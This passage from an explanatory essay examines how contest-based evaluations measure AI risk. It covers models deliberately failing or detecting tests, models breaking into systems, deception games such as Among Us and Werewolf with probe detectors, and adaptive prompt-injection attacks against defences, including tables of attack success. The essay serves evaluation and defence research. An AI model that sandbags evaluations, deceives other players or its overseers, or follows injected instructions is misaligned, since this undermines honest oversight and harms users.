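Other contests have no undefended version, and a passive opponent may not be the easiest one to beat. Lisý and Bowling's method for finding weaknesses won more than four times as much from each of four strong poker programs as it would have from a player who folds every hand. An evaluator who tested the method only against that player would have badly underestimated how much it could win.

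A strategic agent may also treat the evaluator as its opponent and fail on purpose. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

Even where the reply works, it helps only while models fail the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, so the inequality's upper bound on its success rate against defenders is now 100%.

### From a static target to danger in the world

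The opposite inference is that success against a static target shows a model is dangerous. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

That was a reasonable precaution, but the scores were weak evidence that the models could beat a well-defended system. Briefly's summary of the same story, *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, includes the remark that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily", which seems to refer to brute-force attacks by models that can work for long periods. Models have improved greatly since then, but a higher score on the same kind of exercise wouldn't show that they had become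 harder to catch.

Success on a static target is still worth taking seriously, partly because many real systems have hardly any defenders, so the test is fairly realistic for them.

Attackers can also try many targets. Suppose that defenders reduce a model's chance of success to 0.5% per organisation. A hospital might find that reassuring. But if an attacker uses the model against 1,000 organisations, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A government that wants no hospital to be hacked therefore needs a much lower success rate than a single hospital does.

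Axios reported that another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A real incident like this is more direct evidence than a puzzle result because a working company is a more realistic target, but one breach isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

### Deception as skill against detectors

Deception is also a contest, since whether a lie works depends on who hears it. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) turns the party game of the same name into a test of deception. Five crewmates try to finish tasks on a spaceship while two impostors secretly kill them. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until a 50-step limit.

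The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models current in April 2025, assigning models to seats at random. They gave the models the rules but no suggestions about how to lie. Each model got a Deception Elo rating for its play as an impostor and a Detection Elo rating for its play as a crewmate. The usual Elo formula compares an impostor's rating with the crewmates' average rating.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the rest. Smaller models without special training in reasoning were about as good at detection as the leading ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were getting better at deception but not at detection.

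The game's design could produce some of this difference. A model is one of two impostors but only one of five crewmates. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, a model that is 200 points better than the others in both roles makes an impostor team 100 points stronger but a crewmate team only 40 points stronger. Detection ratings would then be closer together than deception ratings, even if models differed as much in their ability to detect lies as in their ability to deceive.

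The comparison between impostors is more reliable, because they all faced the same mix of crewmates. But the ratings can't show whether the impostors were good or the crewmates were bad. If every crewmate became 100 points worse, impostors would win more often without getting any better at lying.

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tried to measure the deception itself, using a version of the test that covered 21 models and 8,718 games. Before and after each meeting, players estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor's deception score is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it during the meeting. If their average estimate falls from 50% to 30%, the impostor scores +0.20.

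In games between copies of the same model, all 21 models had negative average scores, from −0.167 to −0.005. Crewmates usually left a meeting more suspicious of the impostor, yet impostors won 26% of these games. In games between different models, an impostor's rating correlated at only 0.22 with its deception score, and the 95% interval included zero. The rating correlated at 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. Two other rating methods gave similar results.

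Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone, but the scores don't fully support this. During a meeting, crewmates share what they have seen, so their suspicion of a real impostor should rise. A skilled liar might keep the rise small and still get a negative score. To measure the effect of the lie, a researcher would need to know how much suspicion would have risen if the impostor had said nothing. Impostors can also deceive through actions, such as pretending to do a task, and this deception may have worked before the meeting began.

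The same data suggest that the detectors were poor in the games that impostors won most often. The detection score is one minus the average squared error of a crewmate's estimates. For comparison, the last column gives the score of a crewmate who knows only how many impostors there are and suspects everyone else equally:

| Players | Impostors' win rate | Average detection score | Score from equal suspicion |
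|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 6.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 7.7% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 54.4% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 34.8% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

With two impostors, the crewmates' estimates were no better than suspecting everyone equally. These figures suggest that detection was mediocre with one impostor and close to useless with two, although Mirakhor describes it as solved.

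Deception scores also depend on how well the opponents detect lies. Across the 21 models, the correlation between detection and deception scores was −0.75 in games between copies of the same model. A model that detects lies well has to lie to copies that also detect them well, so it may get a low deception score without being a bad liar.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a similar result in WOLF, a version of Werewolf. The werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and other players' judgements of honesty were about 52% accurate. If both figures covered the same statements, a player who believed every statement would have been right 69% of the time. The test measured accuracy against the speakers' own reports of whether they were being honest, which is a weak standard.

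A high deception rating in these games therefore probably reflects poor detectors and efficient killing at least as much as good lying. It also measures ability, and as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out, a game that requires deception doesn't show how willing a model is to deceive elsewhere.

Using the same detector for every liar makes deception scores easier to compare. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) applies one language model to records of the party game Mafia, some played by AI agents and some by people, and checks how often it identifies the two mafia members. Fewer correct identifications indicate better deception. But if the detector is better at interpreting AI writing than human writing, the comparison will be unfair to the AI players.

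A model that fools other players doesn't necessarily fool a detector that uses the model's internal activity, so changing the kind of detector can completely change the result. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the model Phi-4. One probe separated deceptive from honest behaviour in the game almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers caution that a probe might only be recognising words associated with the impostor role.

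### Prompt injection when attackers adapt

In prompt injection evaluations, the system under test is the defender. An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Many evaluations use a fixed list of attacks, so the attacker never reacts to the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve well-known defences against attackers that reacted to them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks' success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

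Even a modest change to the attacks can matter. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, took 48 attacks from a standard benchmark and rewrote them by hand to make them less conspicuous, without changing their goals. The table shows how many succeeded against three defences:

| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| TSGuard | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
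| PIGuard | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

TSGuard was nearly the best of the three defences against the original attacks but clearly the worst against the rewritten ones, so a buyer who relied on the original attacks could have chosen the wrong product. All three defences faced the same rewritten attacks, and an attacker who studied one defence in particular might have done better against it.

Yang and colleagues then trained an agent against a program that kept searching for attacks that still worked. This reduced the attacks' success rate in their main tests from 36.4% to 4.2%. Like KataGo after its nine-round arms race, the agent still needs to be tested against a separately trained attacker.

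Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, varied the attacker's strength. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task for a user and the attacker tries to get it to take an unrelated action. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes, with up to 320 attempts per scenario in total. The first four columns of results show how many scenarios each defender survived for 150 attempts, and the last shows how many it survived for all 320:

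| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

An evaluator with only the three weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score against each one. Adding the second or third attacker would have made the result look more reliable without revealing any weaknesses. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios with 150 attempts and in 34 with 320.

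The attacker's opportunity to learn mattered just as much. In another experiment, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting without any notes on earlier attacks. With the same models and number of attempts, the defender survived 35 of the 100 scenarios when the attacker couldn't carry lessons from one scenario to the next, and 5 when it could.

The researchers switched off the protections that Google adds outside the model, so these figures don't describe Google's products. They also gave the attacker mostly harmless goals, to test whether a model ignores instructions it shouldn't follow, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might follow a harmless injected instruction and still refuse a harmful one.

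*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that did not fail used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

Those 15,000 attacks came from one attacker, so they can't be used to put a limit on another attacker's success rate. If they had been independent draws from all possible attacks, the true rate of leaks would very probably be below 0.03%. The defence's design is a better reason for confidence, because an attacker who persuades the model to reveal a secret still has to get it past the code, which persuasion doesn't affect. Such an argument can apply to untested opponents, and so avoid the conclusion in step 4, but only for leaks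 that the code recognises.

### What a contest-based safety result has to state

A result from a contest can be useful for safety decisions if readers can tell which opponents it covers. For that, the evaluator should report:

- The pool of opponents, including why they are there and whether any of them resemble the people or systems that the tested model is likely to meet.
- The exact version of every model, harness and safeguard on both sides. A result for a model without its usual protections doesn't apply to the product, and an update to either side can make a result out of date.
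- The budgets on both sides, meaning attempts, time, computation and money. A defence that survives 150 attempts may not survive 320.
- How far each side could adapt. Readers need to know whether attackers could learn between attempts or between scenarios, and what they could see. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as it attacked, the number of scenarios that Gemini 4 Argon survived fell from 100 to 92.
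- The effort that went into finding a stronger opponent, with evidence that the search could have found one. Success against a weak system isn't enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke through its own copy's defences in 83 of 100 scenarios, yet found nothing against Gemini 4 Argon, which did have weaknesses.
- The full table of results for each pairing, since an average can hide one opponent that nearly always wins.
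- An anchor, such as a fixed attacker that later evaluators can use again, together with a test in which the defence is absent.

Recording which part of a system stopped each attack can change how we interpret a perfect score. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that does this and can connect any attacker to any defence. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the model behind it refused every attack. The same happened with a second model. The paper therefore also reports a rate that counts only the attacks that the defence itself stopped.

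These details narrow the claim that Gemini 4 Argon resists prompt injection. Without Google's additional protections, it withstood attack in 66 of 100 scenarios. The attackers were 16 agents running on the same model, with 320 attempts per scenario and a fixed set of strategies from earlier attacks. A company that expects weaker attackers can hope for better results, but one whose attackers can keep learning from each success should expect worse and would need a new test to find out how much worse.
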